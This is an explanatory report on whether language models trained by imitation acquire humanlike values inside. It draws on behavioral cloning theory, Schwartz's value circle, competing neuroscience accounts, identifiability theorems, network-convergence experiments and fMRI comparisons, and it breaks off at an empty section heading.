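# Does imitation learning reproduce the internal structure behind human values?

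## The question, and four ways a model can match a person

In imitation learning, a machine learning model learns to reproduce the behavior of demonstrators. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, first learn this way, by learning to continue text that people wrote. Human behavior has internal causes, including lasting aims such as kindness or safety and a brain that registers reward. A model that copies the behavior well might develop internal structure resembling those causes, or it might produce the same behavior in some other way.

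A passenger finds a wallet on a train and hands it in at the next station. A language model controlling a cleaning robot finds another wallet and does the same. The two acts match, but whether anything behind them does depends on what one compares and how much is known about the passenger.

### How a model learns by copying

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioral cloning. Demonstrators leave a record of situations and of the actions they took, and training adjusts the model until it gives those actions high probability. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $D$ for the record. Training then minimizes

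$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to what the demonstrators did. It depends on nothing else, and the formula has no term for goals, rewards, or the inner workings of the model or the demonstrators. A demonstrator need not have goals at all. *LM-GRASP* (2026) applies the method to ordering jobs, and its "expert" is a search program.

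Next-word prediction has the same form. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the token the writer put next. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a special case of behavioral cloning and restates a guarantee. If the family of models under training includes one that reproduces the demonstrators exactly, the gap between the trained model's distribution over whole sequences and theirs shrinks with more demonstrations. On any score from 0 to 1 assigned to finished sequences, the model's average falls short of theirs by no more than that gap. The guarantee is strong, but it covers only sequences. If the family is too limited, small errors can compound, as when a cloned driving policy drifts slowly off the road.

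Developers call this first stage pre-training. The next stage, fine-tuning, trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This is often still behavioral cloning, though the demonstrator may no longer be a person. In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), an expert language model writes the responses that the model in training clones before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's own outputs and shifts the model toward outputs that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score reflects which answers people prefer, while in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly.

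Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that these later stages mostly favor some pre-trained patterns over others. To illustrate, he guesses the probability that a network would produce a difficult mathematical proof at each stage: $10^{-50}$ when untrained, 0.1% after pre-training, 1% after human feedback, and 30% after training with verifiable rewards. Pre-training accounts for nearly all of the improvement in powers of ten, which is how Byrnes counts, although nearly all of the increase in finished proofs comes later. Byrnes also allows that the rule of thumb may fail as reinforcement learning grows, and its share of training has grown. A finished chatbot is therefore a poor example of pure imitation, because anything found inside it could come from the copying or from the scoring.

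### Looking inside

A neural network turns its input into a series of vectors. Each vector is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A representation is a pattern in these numbers, or in a brain's activity, that stands for something and that later computation uses.

Researchers look for representations with two main tools, probes and steering. A probe is a simple classifier, or just a direction in the space, that detects a property from the network's activity, such as whether the text describes theft. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activity while the network runs and watching how its behavior changes. The difference matters because a probe can pick up information that doesn't affect what the network does next.

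Researchers usually measure human brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). While a person in a scanner looks, listens or decides, fMRI tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, in small blocks of tissue that each hold many thousands of neurons.

### Two things called value

Suppose the passenger on the train cares about honesty. That is a personal value, meaning a lasting aim or standard that applies across situations. The passenger also has some expectation of how each option for the wallet will turn out, whether in thanks, embarrassment or two hundred dollars. Neuroscientists and reinforcement learning researchers call that expectation "value" too, but in this report it is called reward value. "Human values" in the title means personal values.

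Reward value has the better worked-out theory. Let $V(s)$ be the reward a learner expects from situation $s$ onward. On moving to a new situation $s'$ and receiving reward $r$, the learner can compute a reward prediction error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. A passenger who expects a nod from the station clerk and gets fifty dollars from a grateful owner has a positive error, and the learner raises its estimate for next time. Some dopamine neurons respond in a way that closely parallels this quantity, as an essay in Asterisk recounts. These cells sit in the midbrain and send their signals to the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps select actions, and to the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead.

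*Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making* describes an experiment in which Brosch and colleagues compared brain activity for personal values and ordinary preferences. Participants in a scanner rated behaviors such as "correcting injustice" for importance, mixed with activities such as eating an apple, which they rated for liking. Both scales ran from 1 to 4. The liking trials activated the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower middle part of the frontal lobe) and posterior cingulate and parietal areas, a network known from work on economic choice. The importance trials produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the dorsal striatum.

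That is a modest reason to keep the two apart. The trials differed in more than the kind of value. Asking people what matters to them invites them to think about themselves, and researchers have often linked the medial prefrontal cortex to self-reflection. The dorsal striatum's appearance also suggests that the two systems overlap. In a second fMRI experiment, *Moral Concepts Set Decision Strategies to Abstract Values*, participants chose between pairs of words for abstract values. The task engaged parietal, cingulate and frontal regions in people with a mainly altruistic outlook, and the left amygdala in people with a mainly egocentric one. Neither experiment follows a value through to an act like returning a wallet, and the human side of the comparison is still only roughly known.

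### Schwartz's circle

Psychologists have used questionnaires to map personal values in more detail than neuroscientists have. The leading map comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations and guide a person's life. Values are beliefs tied to emotion, and each person ranks them by importance. They usually influence people without being noticed. Schwartz (2022) writes that people become aware of their values when a choice sets two cherished ones against each other.

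The theory has ten values. In the order below they form a circle, with the last next to the first.

| Value | What it aims at |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability |
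| Conformity | Holding back impulses that would upset others or break norms |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature |

Neighboring values share a motive, and opposite values conflict. Achievement sits across from benevolence because pursuing personal success often requires neglecting a friend who needs help. It sits beside power because pursuing success also tends to bring status. Two axes summarize the arrangement. One runs from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence), and the other from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement.

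*Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* describes how Schwartz and Bilsky first found the circle. They took answers to an older survey and used a statistical method that places closely correlated items near each other on a map, and the values formed a ring. Schwartz reports supporting evidence from samples in 67 nations. *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, later divided the same ring into 19 narrower values. In *Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals With Schwartz's Human Values*, Tevrüz, Turgut and Çinko (2015) surveyed 593 students in Istanbul and recovered a circle, but did not find the expected opposition to openness to change.

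The arrangement also predicts that if an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the others will fall steadily around the circle to the opposite side. More than 35,000 people in the European Social Survey rated the statement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated with universalism and hedonism, and disagreement with conformity and tradition, as expected from the positions of these values.

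People who rank the values quite differently share the same circle, so you can't use it to predict who returns the wallet. The circle is a pattern in many people's answers, which Schwartz explains by the conflicts people run into when they act on their values. A model that had only learned which value words go together might produce a similar circle without having any such conflicts.

### Where values come from

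Schwartz's theory describes how values relate to one another and explains less about the mechanism that produces them. It does offer one clue, which is that people adjust their values to their circumstances. They tend to give more importance to values they can readily attain and less to those they are blocked from pursuing. For example, workers whose jobs leave them free to choose come to value self-direction more. Power and security follow the opposite pattern and become more important when people lack them. Something in the brain must therefore connect an abstract aim with how life is going. Two accounts of that connection have shaped the debate about AI.

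Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. It makes up over nine-tenths of the brain's volume and starts with nothing useful in it. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution fixed its circuits, which send the reward and other teaching signals that shape what the learning part learns. In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes claims that every human desire, including compassion and the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from this innate reward function.

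Genes cannot specify which neurons will come to represent "a stranger's wallet" or "a colleague I admire", so they cannot wire those neurons to shame or pride. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors solve this problem by learning to predict what the steering part is about to do. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives the example of a gosling. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude innate detector fires at anything vaguely mother-like, and a Thought Assessor with access to visual input learns to fire along with it. After that window, the learning stops and the assessor responds to one particular goose (or boot, or box). Because genes fix where the assessor's output goes, innate circuits can use it to reward the gosling for staying close.

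He proposes that people have an innate drive to feel liked or admired, which works through brief, involuntary echoes of what others feel. In his account, the passenger imagines the owner's relief, or a friend's contempt for a thief. The echo of that feeling reaches the steering part, and reward or discomfort follows.

The evidence for this is suggestive. *Asterisk* lists one study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, and another that traced a loneliness-like state to particular hypothalamic circuits. Both fit the idea that evolution put detailed instructions into the steering part of the brain. Neither study examines anything close to human honesty, and even this sympathetic essay acknowledges that Byrnes has not fully worked out the biology of Thought Assessors. In his most telling argument, he writes that when psychologists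 have tried to teach psychopaths to care about others, they have taught them to fake empathy better. If that is right, someone can understand what it means to care about others without being motivated to do so.

Beren Millidge, who also works between neuroscience and machine learning, accepts much of this anatomy but thinks human values are mainly linguistic concepts. The cortex learns them as it learns everything else, by predicting its input, and a good part of that input is other people talking about right and wrong. It learns to represent "honesty" as close to "trust" and far from "theft". Low-level reward then gives some of these concepts a positive or negative valence, which spreads to nearby concepts.

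The concepts influence behavior in two ways. A person can plan by asking what one should do in a situation and using their learned model of the world to answer. The cortex can also send its evaluation to the reward areas, which then train habits of thought that fit it. Millidge thinks these routes dominate because basic rewards become sparse once people have food and shelter, so culture guides behavior instead. The account, which Millidge calls highly speculative, easily explains why values differ between societies and can change after a conversation.

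Byrnes disputes the premise about sparse rewards. He argues that a person who is warm and fed still wants status, and that this desire is as basic as hunger. He also doubts that words themselves matter, since people can value one meaning of a word and not another. Millidge partly accepts both objections. He agrees that status is a primary reward, and says that by "linguistic" he means abstract concepts in the cortex, which language mostly tracks. But he argues that people pursue status by living up to whatever the people around them admire, so learned concepts still determine what they do. The remaining difference is mostly one of emphasis, with Byrnes stressing the source of the motivation and Millidge stressing what it attaches to.

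This matters for a model trained on text. Byrnes notes that such a model imitates without wanting to. In a person, predicting speech involves hearing, while producing it involves commands to the larynx, and people imitate because some reward, conscious or not, favors it. Pre-training turns the observed next word directly into the model's output. Byrnes still expects the model to pick up humanlike desires, habits and beliefs, because they underlie the behavior it copies. But it would lack a steering part to produce or maintain those desires, which makes him pessimistic about later AI. Millidge expects a text-trained model to form humanlike value concepts, and better ones with scale, because it learns from much the same material as people do, by much the same method. These concepts would lack the charge until reinforcement learning supplied some, and "honesty" would lie near "good" only because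 people write that way. Millidge leaves open whether such training attaches reward to the existing concepts or builds new ones.

### Four kinds of match

The passenger and the robot can now match in four senses.

Matched outputs means that the model acts or answers as people do on the cases tested, as when the robot hands in the wallet. A stricter test would vary the amount of cash, whether there is a name inside and whether anyone is watching, then check whether the robot's choices change where people's do. Behavioral cloning trains directly for matched outputs.

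Matched geometry concerns which items lie near each other inside the model and which are opposed. If returning a wallet is close to benevolence and far from power in the robot's internal activity, as it would be on Schwartz's circle, the geometry matches in that respect. The robot could have this geometry and still keep the wallet, just as a thief can know what honesty is and still steal.

With matched function, the model's internal representation plays the same causal role in choice as its human counterpart. Suppose the passenger returns the wallet out of concern for its owner. Researchers could look for a representation of the owner's welfare in the robot, weaken it by steering, and see whether the robot starts keeping wallets. If the robot still returns them, perhaps because a learned rule about lost property is enough to produce the behavior, then it matches the passenger only in output.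 This test requires a claim about what motivates people as well as one about the model, and for values the claim about people is usually weaker.

Matched origin means that the same kind of process forms the representation, and keeps updating it, in the person and the model. The passenger's honesty grew out of some mixture of innate drives and upbringing, and the clerk's smile or the owner's coldness may still change it. The robot's honesty came from adjusting parameters to predict text, followed by whatever scoring its developers added. The origins differ on Byrnes's account because the robot lacks the innate drives. Millidge's account gives a partial match, since both learn predictively from a shared culture.

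These kinds of match do not form a hierarchy in which each one guarantees those below it. Two sisters with the same innate drives and upbringing match in their origins about as closely as any two minds can, but one may keep the wallet when the other would not.

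## What matching behavior can settle about the inside

Developers train a model to match human outputs and can test directly whether it does. Without separate training, the other three kinds of match arise only if copying behavior closely enough requires them. Whether it does depends on what the training loss constrains.

### What the cloning loss pins down

The behavioral cloning loss is easier to read when its terms are grouped by situation. Write $D(a \mid s)$ for the share of demonstrators who took action $a$ in situation $s$. Then

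$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[H\big(D(\cdot \mid s)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(D(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The entropy $H$ measures how much the demonstrators varied among themselves, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures the gap between the demonstrators' probabilities and the model's, and is zero only when they agree. So if the family of models is flexible enough, the loss is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities equal the demonstrators' in every recorded situation.

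Suppose 80 of 100 passengers in the same situation hand in a lost wallet. A model that gives handing it in a probability of 80% has a cross-entropy loss of 0.500, and a model that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.545. Every network that outputs 80% has the same loss of 0.500, whatever its hidden layers do. Situations missing from the training data don't affect the loss either, so it doesn't constrain what the model does in them.

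The 80% figure also averages over different people. It could come from eighty passengers who would always return a wallet and twenty who never would, or from a hundred who would each return it 80% of the time. Long texts help distinguish these cases, because the earlier sentences often show what kind of person is writing.

### Rearranging a layer

It is easy to build two networks with the same outputs and different activity inside. Suppose a hidden layer produces a vector $h$ and the next step multiplies it by a matrix $W$. Take any invertible matrix $A$, replace $h$ with $Ah$, and replace $W$ with $WA^{-1}$. For every input,

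$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) = Wh.$$

With $h = (3, 1)$ and $W = (2, 1)$, the result is 7. Let $A$ turn $(x, y)$ into $(x + y,\ x - y)$. The layer's activity becomes $(4, 2)$, the weights become $(1.5, 0.5)$, and the result is still 7.

The rearranged network holds the same information and uses it in the same way. A probe or steering direction that worked on the original still works after a matching adjustment. But two networks that perform the same computation can differ in geometry, because $A$ can change distances and angles by stretching one direction a hundredfold and leaving the others alone.

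Two language models with the same outputs can differ at the last layer by little more than a rearrangement of this kind. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its last hidden vector and a vector for that token. Suppose two models of the same width give identical probabilities after every text, and their token vectors point in enough different directions. Then each model's last hidden vector is a linear function of the other's. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports an "all-or-none" theorem. Under specific conditions, a linear property, such as a concept lying along a fixed direction, holds either in all models with the same output distribution or in none.

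That constrains the inside of the model, but only if the probabilities are identical. A model can be wrong by a factor of a hundred about the probability of a very rare token with almost no increase in its loss, yet the solution for the hidden vector depends on the logarithm of that probability.

The cases that matter for human values are those where no rearrangement turns one computation into the other. For example, one robot might act out of concern for the wallet's owner while another follows a rule about lost property. If the second robot never computes anything about the owner's welfare, no matrix can recover that welfare from its activity.

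### One policy, many motives

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reward a person is pursuing from their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a limit on it. They assume the observer already knows the person's whole policy $\pi$, meaning what the person would do in every situation, so further observation adds nothing. They then model the person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function $R$ scores each action in each situation. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, reasoning and bias. A pair fits the person if $p(R) = \pi$.

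For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to $\pi$. One such planner outputs $\pi$ for every reward function, which proves the claim.

That planner is absurd, and one might expect a preference for simple explanations to get rid of it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Since any fitting pair yields the policy as soon as one applies $p$ to $R$, no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But several absurd pairs cost only a few lines more than the policy:

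- a planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with those same rewards negated

These pairs are close to the shortest possible. A sensible account of the person is probably considerably longer, because it must also record biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last claim with examples, but it is a conjecture. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen pair short.

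A more troubling alternative is to flip the sign of every reward in the sensible pair and have the planner flip the signs back before planning. The policy is the same and the program is barely longer, but the rewards now describe a person with the opposite preferences.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose a passenger chooses option $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}},$$

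where $r_i$ is the reward of the option and $\beta$ measures rationality. A willing passenger has rewards of 2 for handing in the wallet and 0 for keeping it, with $\beta = 1$. A perverse passenger has rewards of −2 and 0, with $\beta = -1$, and so tends to do what she likes least. Both hand in the wallet with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 88%.

The willing and perverse passengers' outcomes differ when something acts on the reward or the rationality separately. If a competent assistant takes over and pursues each passenger's rewards, it hands in the willing passenger's wallet and keeps the perverse one's. If therapy changes the perverse passenger's $\beta$ from −1 to 1, she hands in wallets only 12% of the time. If a researcher could raise the reward for handing in by 1, the willing passenger's rate would rise to 95% while the perverse passenger's would fall to 73%.

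Offering a third option, such as leaving the wallet on the seat, does little to tell the two passengers apart unless the observer knows how much they value it. If both value it at 1, the willing passenger picks it 24% of the time and the perverse one 4%. But a perverse passenger who valued it at −1 would also pick it 24% of the time.

In a network, this double negative is the rearrangement described earlier, with $A = -1$. The stored number has the opposite sign, and the next step reverses it. We can tell which sign amounts to wanting only from the number's other uses. In people, reward also drives learning and goes with feelings, so a passenger who hates handing in wallets should show it in some other way, even if they still hand them in at the station desk.

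Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of what looking inside can add. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She might want money, estimate her chance of winning from the cards, and call if it is above a half. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, estimate her chance from his confidence, and call if it is below a half. Both procedures lead to the same decision here, but anyone who could read the one she used could tell which goal she had, provided the variables mean what their names suggest. The variables in brains and trained networks don't come with names, so researchers have to establish their meanings first.

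People judge each other's motives, often with some agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share assumptions beyond simplicity, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. A cloned model can copy a policy without them, but anyone who wants to say what the model values has to make them.

### Two skulls

The poker procedures are invented, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared real networks that produce the same outputs through different computations. Each network takes the position of one pixel and outputs its color. Running it on every position produces a single picture, which is the network's complete behavior. Each hidden neuron's output can also be drawn as a picture, which lets us see how the network builds the final image.

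Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred some of these networks years earlier. A visitor saw 15 images and picked favorites, and the program mutated and sometimes crossed the networks behind them. The site set no target. One line of descent led to a skull, and others led to a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in a standard layered form that performs the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull image. They used gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Training ran for 100,000 steps on every pixel of a 256-by-256 grid, and the resulting image looks the same as the original.

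In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. The copy has no such symmetry until its output layer and assembles the two halves of the face separately. The researchers also changed individual weights, one at a time. Changing some weights in the bred skull network opens the mouth or closes one eye while the picture remains a skull, and changing one weight in the bred apple network swings the stem. In the copies, changing a weight usually distorts the picture and breaks whatever symmetry it had. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network stores one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because parts that should be independent disturb each other.

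Kumar and colleagues tested whether the copy might hold the same orderly features in rearranged form. They redrew each layer along its main directions of variation and also varied the weights in random directions. The redrawn layers looked only slightly tidier, and the random changes still produced meaningless distortions in the copy and orderly changes in the bred skull. Copies built with only a standard type of neuron were also fractured. These checks don't cover every possible rearrangement, and "orderly" is a judgment by eye, although the researchers published every sweep of individual weights for others to inspect.

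Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, makes the general theoretical point, without experiments, that different internal mechanisms can produce the same results under every intervention if we can intervene only on what is outwardly observable.

The skull result may not carry over to language models. The copy learned a single picture, so it gained nothing by treating symmetry as a general rule, while a language model meets the same regularities in millions of texts. The bred network also had an unusual history, in which symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, well before anything resembling a skull, and later generations built on it. In older work that Kumar and colleagues cite, the same breeding algorithm produced more bloated networks when it was run toward a target image without people making the selections. That suggests the fixed target matters more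 than the choice between breeding and gradient descent. Large language models are also trained toward a fixed target, but a much broader one. Kumar and colleagues allow that training on enough skulls might eventually lead a network to handle the two halves of the image together, but they leave that experiment to others.

The evidence from language models in "Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" consists largely of odd errors. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong in all three. GPT-4 got both right, which could mean that separate pieces of arithmetic merged, or that more training covered the gaps between them. The paper's skull experiment is a reason not to assume they merged. A network trained to copy another network's image of a skull reproduced it perfectly but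 computed it very differently. This proves that such a mismatch is possible, but not that it is common in large models.

### Agreement that ends where training ends

Training on the skull covered every input, but most tasks have inputs that training doesn't cover, and internal differences can show up in behavior on those inputs. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward, reached qualitatively different solutions despite identical settings and identical outputs during training. Each network's internal activity on the training inputs partly predicted which solution it had found.

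Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied the problem on a larger scale, with 3,400 networks and four tasks. One task was to remember the latest signal on each of several channels. They stopped training each network once it reached a set error, so that networks on the same task had similar losses. When they then doubled the length of the trials, or the delay in one task, the networks' errors differed.

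The two wallet robots could diverge in the same way. At a railway station, concern for the owner and a lost-property rule would normally lead to the same action. They might lead to different actions if the robot learns that the owner stole the money that morning from the woman in the next seat. If the training text contains few cases like that, matching behavior in the ordinary case is poor evidence of what the robot will do in this one.

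### Why hard tasks leave less room

The examples so far have been small, and defenders of convergence think that is why the solutions vary. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so systems that succeed at them will be more alike. They call this the contravariance principle. Many mechanisms can tell a circle from a square on a gray background, but far fewer can recognize a thousand kinds of object in photographs, in any light and from any angle. Each added requirement can rule out mechanisms but can't introduce new ones.

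Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a version of this idea in *Contravariance Theory*. They measure difficulty one layer at a time. Let $d$ be the number of units in a layer and $m$ the smallest number the layer must use to perform the task to a given accuracy. A unit counts as used if its nonlinear response affects later layers. Suppose two networks perform the task, and at two neighboring layers a linear map plus a shift turns one network's activity into the other's. Then at least a fraction $m/d$ of the first network's units in the earlier layer match individual units in the other network, up to scale.

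The reason is easiest to see with a ReLU, a common kind of unit whose output is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. Its response therefore has a kink at the threshold, which a linear map of this kind can't erase. If the two networks had their kinks in different places, their next layers could not match linearly.

Another theorem assumes only that two networks match in their final layer. If both networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no layer contains redundant units, then the layer before it must match too, and so on back through the earlier layers. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. Together with the result about language models' last layers, it suggests how identical next-word probabilities might determine much of what happens in earlier layers. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, individual units match only inside each layer's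 attention and feedforward parts, while the running total passed from layer to layer matches only up to a linear map.

Besides minimality, the theorems require the parameters to avoid an exceptional set, which is vanishingly small but which training could in principle favor. The outputs must also match closely. In the approximate version, an error at the final layer can grow by some factor with each layer back toward the input. If that factor were 2, ten layers would multiply the squared error by about a million, and the bound could become too loose to guarantee anything. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated these factors for standard architectures.

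They argue that real networks often use much of each layer, since language models have kept getting better at prediction as they grew, which suggests that the added units help. Testing this would require removing units and measuring how much performance drops. The theorems don't apply to the skulls in any case, because producing a single picture is an easy task and the rewritten skull network contains only 24 distinct patterns of activity, with other units just copying earlier ones forward.

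Huang and colleagues' networks partly support the principle. On harder tasks, such as those with more channels to remember, the networks' internal dynamics were more alike, and so was their behavior on the longer trials. Their weights were less alike, but this is consistent with the theory because many settings of the weights can implement the same computation. The measure of dynamics, however, tracks how activity unfolds over time. When the researchers compared the networks' representations, they found that the same factors did not constrain them in the same way.

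Networks may also agree because their training methods share a bias. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to look for solutions that ordinary training misses, by penalizing each new network when the activity of earlier ones can linearly predict its own. The resulting networks still solved standard neuroscience tasks but had different geometry and dynamics, and some did better under difficult conditions not seen in training. So ordinary training had kept finding the same kind of solution even though the tasks allowed others.

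This weakens the step from "two trained networks agree" to "a network and a brain will agree", since evolution and childhood have their own biases. A defender of convergence can reply that these tasks were still too easy. Even without such a penalty, convergence can be partial. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task with the same loss developed several different internal structures, although most runs produced a fairly independent group of neurons for one of the rhythms.

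### What human text adds

By this standard, predicting human text is very hard, because the same model has to continue eulogies, ransom notes, divorce filings and advice to a friend who found a wallet. A shortcut that works for one kind of text fails on another. Narrower records of behavior leave more room for shortcuts, and critics suspect that Centaur, a language model trained on ten million choices from psychology experiments, relies on them. Comparisons of separately trained language models find some convergence.

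Text also records more than choices. The willing passenger and the perverse one would look the same in a register of returned wallets, but they would write different diaries. The willing passenger writes that she kept picturing the owner searching her bag. The perverse passenger writes that she is furious with herself and can't explain why she did it. To predict both diaries, a model needs an internal representation of what a person wanted, separate from what the person did, and it must connect that representation to regret, excuses and later decisions. I know of no better argument for expecting imitation to reproduce the structure behind behavior, because these connections distinguish the two passengers.

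Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because writing a diary is also an action and so is part of the policy. A planner that makes people misreport their wishes would fit the diaries equally well. To rule it out, we need the normative assumption that people mostly mean what they write. Readers routinely assume this, and it is usually reasonable. The assumption fails when people flatter themselves or invent reasons afterward. Even sincere writers may leave things out, since Schwartz observes that values mostly influence people without their noticing.

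There is a larger gap between predicting writers and being like one of them. A model trained on everyone's text must represent both the honest passenger's values and the thief's, and switch between them depending on whose text it is predicting. Because this task is hard, training favors a good internal variable for what the current writer cares about. But that doesn't mean any one setting of the variable governs what the model does when it controls a robot.

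Yamins and Nayebi's theorems compare networks that solve the same task, but a brain's task is not to predict text. For systems that learn different tasks from a shared world, Yamins and Nayebi cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that such systems still develop similar internal representations. They expect the similarity to be weaker in this case, and they describe the support for the hypothesis as mostly empirical so far.

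### When each side is right

The argument from hard tasks works for a representation when good prediction requires it, the network has little spare capacity, and the system it is compared with faces much the same problem. The difference between willing and grudging honesty probably meets the first condition, because so much writing depends on it. Whether large models meet the second still has to be measured. The third holds better for understanding other people, which humans and language models both have to do, than for being moved by that understanding.

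The skeptical argument works when the record of behavior is narrow, when a simple rule predicts behavior as well as real concern would, or when the case in question is far from anything in the training text. It also works when two accounts of a person differ only in which part they label the reward. More behavioral data can't settle that dispute, but experiments on the network's internals might, if researchers can first agree on what would count as wanting in a network.

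Neither argument can show that two similar networks developed in the same way. If a hard task had only one solution, a bred network and a trained one would both reach it, so their similarity would not be evidence that they got there by the same process.

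## Comparing language models with brain recordings

Researchers can record activity in a person's brain and in a language model as each reads the same sentence. Comparing the two can test the argument from hard tasks. If there are only a few ways to understand text, activity in a model that has learned to predict text should resemble activity in the brain of someone reading it.

In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies of this kind from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that models and brains may share abstract structure. Most studies find a resemblance, but researchers disagree about what it consists of, and the answer depends a good deal on how they measure it.

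### From a story to a brain score

Of the 25 studies, 22 used an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from a network's activity. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) applied one to brain recordings of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in a scanner. Of these, 49 listened in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French. The audiobook lasted a little over an hour and a half, split into nine runs, and the scanner took a brain image every two seconds.

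The model gets the same text that the people heard. Yang and colleagues used mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words. For each word, a layer of mBERT produces a vector of 768 numbers. Blood flow lags several seconds behind the neurons' activity, so to align the model with the brain recordings in time, the researchers spread each word's vector over the following seconds in the shape of a typical blood response.

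Next comes the regression. Let each row of $X$ hold the model's activity at one moment, and the matching row of $Y$ the activity in each brain region. Ridge regression finds the weights $W$ that minimize

$$\lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2.$$

The second term penalizes large weights. Without it, a regression with hundreds of inputs would fit the noise in the recordings along with the signal. The researchers fit the weights on eight runs, predict the ninth, and correlate the prediction $\hat{y}$ with the recording $y$ in each region. They repeat this with each run held out in turn and average the nine correlations.

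Even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the same person hearing the same sentence twice produces two different recordings. Researchers estimate the best reachable score, the noise ceiling $c$, from how well repeated recordings or recordings of different people agree. Many then divide by it:

$$\text{brain score} = \frac{\operatorname{corr}(\hat{y}, y)}{c}.$$

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, estimated a ceiling of 0.32 for people reading short sentences. Dividing a correlation of 0.21 by that ceiling gives a brain score of about 0.65, the highest among the 19 language models Parra compared. Yang and colleagues report small correlations, which they do not divide by a ceiling. The highest was 0.038 when averaged over large networks of brain regions.

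The regression can also reweight, ignore and combine the model's features freely. A high score therefore means that a weighted sum of those features can predict the brain's response, which is a fairly weak kind of resemblance. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* describes a check on such fits for twenty vision models. The researchers generated artificial answers from one model at a time and found that the model that produced the answers did not always fit them best.

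### Comparing how sentences are arranged

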